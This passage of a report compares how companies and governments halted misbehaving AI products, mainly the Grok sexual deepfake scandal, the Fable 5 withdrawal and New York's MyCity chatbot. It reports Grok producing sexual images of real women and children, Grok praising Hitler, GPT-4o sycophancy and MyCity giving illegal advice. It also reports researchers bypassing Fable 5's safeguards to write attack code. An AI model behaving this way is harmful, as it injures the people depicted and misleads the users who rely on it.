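In the next scandal, in late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok's image tools to undress real women and children in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that Grok generated and X distributed at least 23,000 sexual images of children. Users asked for such pictures and the tool supplied them, so this differed from Bing's erratic behaviour.

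Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, the first time a state had acted directly against the service, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. Malaysia followed the next day. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported growing concern among authorities around the world.

Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator tried to get the fault fixed while the tool stayed online. It sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding technical protections. The replies concentrated on letting users report bad images and did not address risks from "the design and operation" of the tool, according to the regulator's statement in Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). The regulator called the block a precaution while legal proceedings continued, and said it would last until there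 were effective safeguards. This is a good reason to move from restriction to a pause, because users can report an image only after someone has made it.

xAI at first answered press enquiries with the words "legacy media lies", as Star Tribune's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) recounts. It then limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January, after the first two blocks and on the day California announced an investigation, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. DW reported that this applied to paying users too. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, which left the law to decide where people were protected.

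The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block five days later, after officials checked xAI's safeguards and said they were satisfied. Malaysia restored access within two weeks of its own block, after meeting with the company, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would also restore access. It had received written or public promises of "service improvement" and warned that it could suspend Grok again, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

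xAI seems not to have fully kept its promises. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. Hosting an old image is different from making a new one, so the report doesn't prove that the new safeguards had failed. But officials who let a product return on the basis of a promise need a way to check months later whether the company has kept it.

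Britain and the European Union investigated Grok without blocking it. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still giving updates on its investigation in October. The EU opened its investigation in late January, and in December Vergnolle still treated it as a test of whether Europe can enforce its existing law on social media. An EU ban on tools that undress people in photographs took effect the same week in December. The Asian blocks came much faster and probably helped to force the restrictions of 14 January, but Grok was available again before anyone had established what the company should have done differently.

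### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest halt so far followed a government order unrelated to how a chatbot spoke to users. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

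The order restricted only some users and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government sent its letter in response to a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities, with working attack code for one of them. It did not publish the letter, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) complained that industry and the public were left guessing at the threat. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) later explained that the Commerce Department had relied on two legal grounds, a power over emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable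 risk of reaching foreign military intelligence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). The stated concern was therefore who might get the model and what they might do with it. Neither the legal grounds nor Kessler's testimony mentions threats, delusions or other erratic behaviour. A bypass does make a model produce output its developer didn't want, but only because someone has worked to get it. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find some bypasses.

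The government did not accuse Anthropic of rushing either. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it, two governments and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before launch. If the company's own account is even roughly right, careful testing did not prevent the halt.

Anthropic objected that one narrow bypass should not be enough to recall a model from hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. It also reported that several weaker models, some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same attack code. This is a strong argument if the Amazon report was the government's only evidence. Kessler said the government made its own assessments,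 which outsiders cannot examine. But the other models stayed on sale, which is easier to explain if the bypass was minor.

Some of Mythos 5's users regained access on 26 June. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June, and it returned the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic had added a safeguard that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what the company had agreed to do:

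- look for security risks and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models
- report malicious activity.

He added that the controls could return. Those are continuing duties, with no test result that would settle whether the model was safe.

The halt itself was hurried. Kessler said there had been no review across government departments and that the law did not require one. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. Mayer Brown said it was unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in the world on these grounds. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, under a published and fair process.

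Governments can also restrict a model before release, so users don't lose something they already have. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its next models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Kessler later told the committee that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

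New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had described illegal practices as legal, including employers taking a share of workers' tips and landlords turning away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, saying that new technology needs real use before its faults can be fixed. The city added stronger warnings. Microsoft had made the same argument for Bing, but the city's record was worse because reporters had already identified the wrong answers and the city could have checked them against its own laws. The wrong answers were most likely to hurt waiters and tenants who had never used the chatbot. It was still online when Adams left office, and in January 2026 his successor, Zohran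 Mamdani, said he planned to close it, mainly because it was costly and of little use.

### What the cases have in common

| Product | Fault | Response | Time until return | Condition for return | Haste admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa, May 2023 | Diet advice to people with eating disorders | NEDA withdrew it | Apparently never returned | An investigation | No |
| MyCity, March 2024 | Illegal advice to businesses | The city kept it online with warnings | Not halted | None | No |
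| Gemini, February 2024 | Wrong images of people | Google paused one function | Six months | Improvement and extensive testing | Brin admitted poor testing |
| Apple's summaries, January 2025 | False news headlines | Apple paused them for news and entertainment apps | Six months, in a test version | Unspecified improvements | No |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy | OpenAI rolled back the update | Service continued | New launch rules for later updates | No, but OpenAI admitted a wrong decision |
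| Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | xAI paused public replies | Days | Removal of the old instructions | No |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexual images of real people | X restricted it, and three countries blocked it | 5 to 22 days | Safeguards or promises of them | No |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Safeguards that a user could bypass | Anthropic withdrew both under a government order | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 19 for Fable 5 | A new safeguard and continuing duties | No |

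No company or authority gave a rushed release as the reason for halting a product, and none made a slower process the only condition for bringing one back. Companies have legal reasons not to admit that they hurried, so their silence is weak evidence about what caused the faults. The conditions for return are better evidence of what companies and authorities cared about, and most of these conditions were about the fault itself.

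Who bore the harm explains the responses better than how severe it was. Google paused a function for six months over pictures that were mostly embarrassing, and the embarrassment was Google's own. X left Grok running while people were using it to make sexual images of children, which hurt people who might never have used Grok. X imposed its main restrictions after governments had made the fault harmful to X as well. Two companies with very different managers are weak evidence for a rule, but MyCity and the first month of Apple's errors fit it too.

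It also mattered how easily a company could halt one part of its product. Google, Apple and xAI each switched off one function and kept the rest running, and OpenAI had an older version ready. Of the halts in the table, only Tessa's involved a company or charity voluntarily withdrawing its whole chatbot. The length of a halt depended mostly on how long the repair took. xAI could delete a few lines of instructions in days, but Google needed a new image model and new tests.

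Companies mostly dealt with erratic behaviour themselves, while governments stepped in over what people could deliberately do with a product. A plausible reason is that hardly anyone wants a chatbot to praise Hitler or invent headlines, but a company may lose customers if it removes a tool some of them want. Turkey's order is an exception, and so is MyCity, which a government ran and failed to repair.

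The cases in the table are also the ones that became news, so they can't show how often companies and governments halt misbehaving products. If a company restores an earlier model without announcing it, there is no public record. OpenAI hadn't announced the April update to GPT-4o before users noticed the flattery. It had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year, and rolling one back made headlines around the world. Products that stay online with a known fault are even harder to count, because someone has to find the fault, publish it and check months later whether anything has changed.
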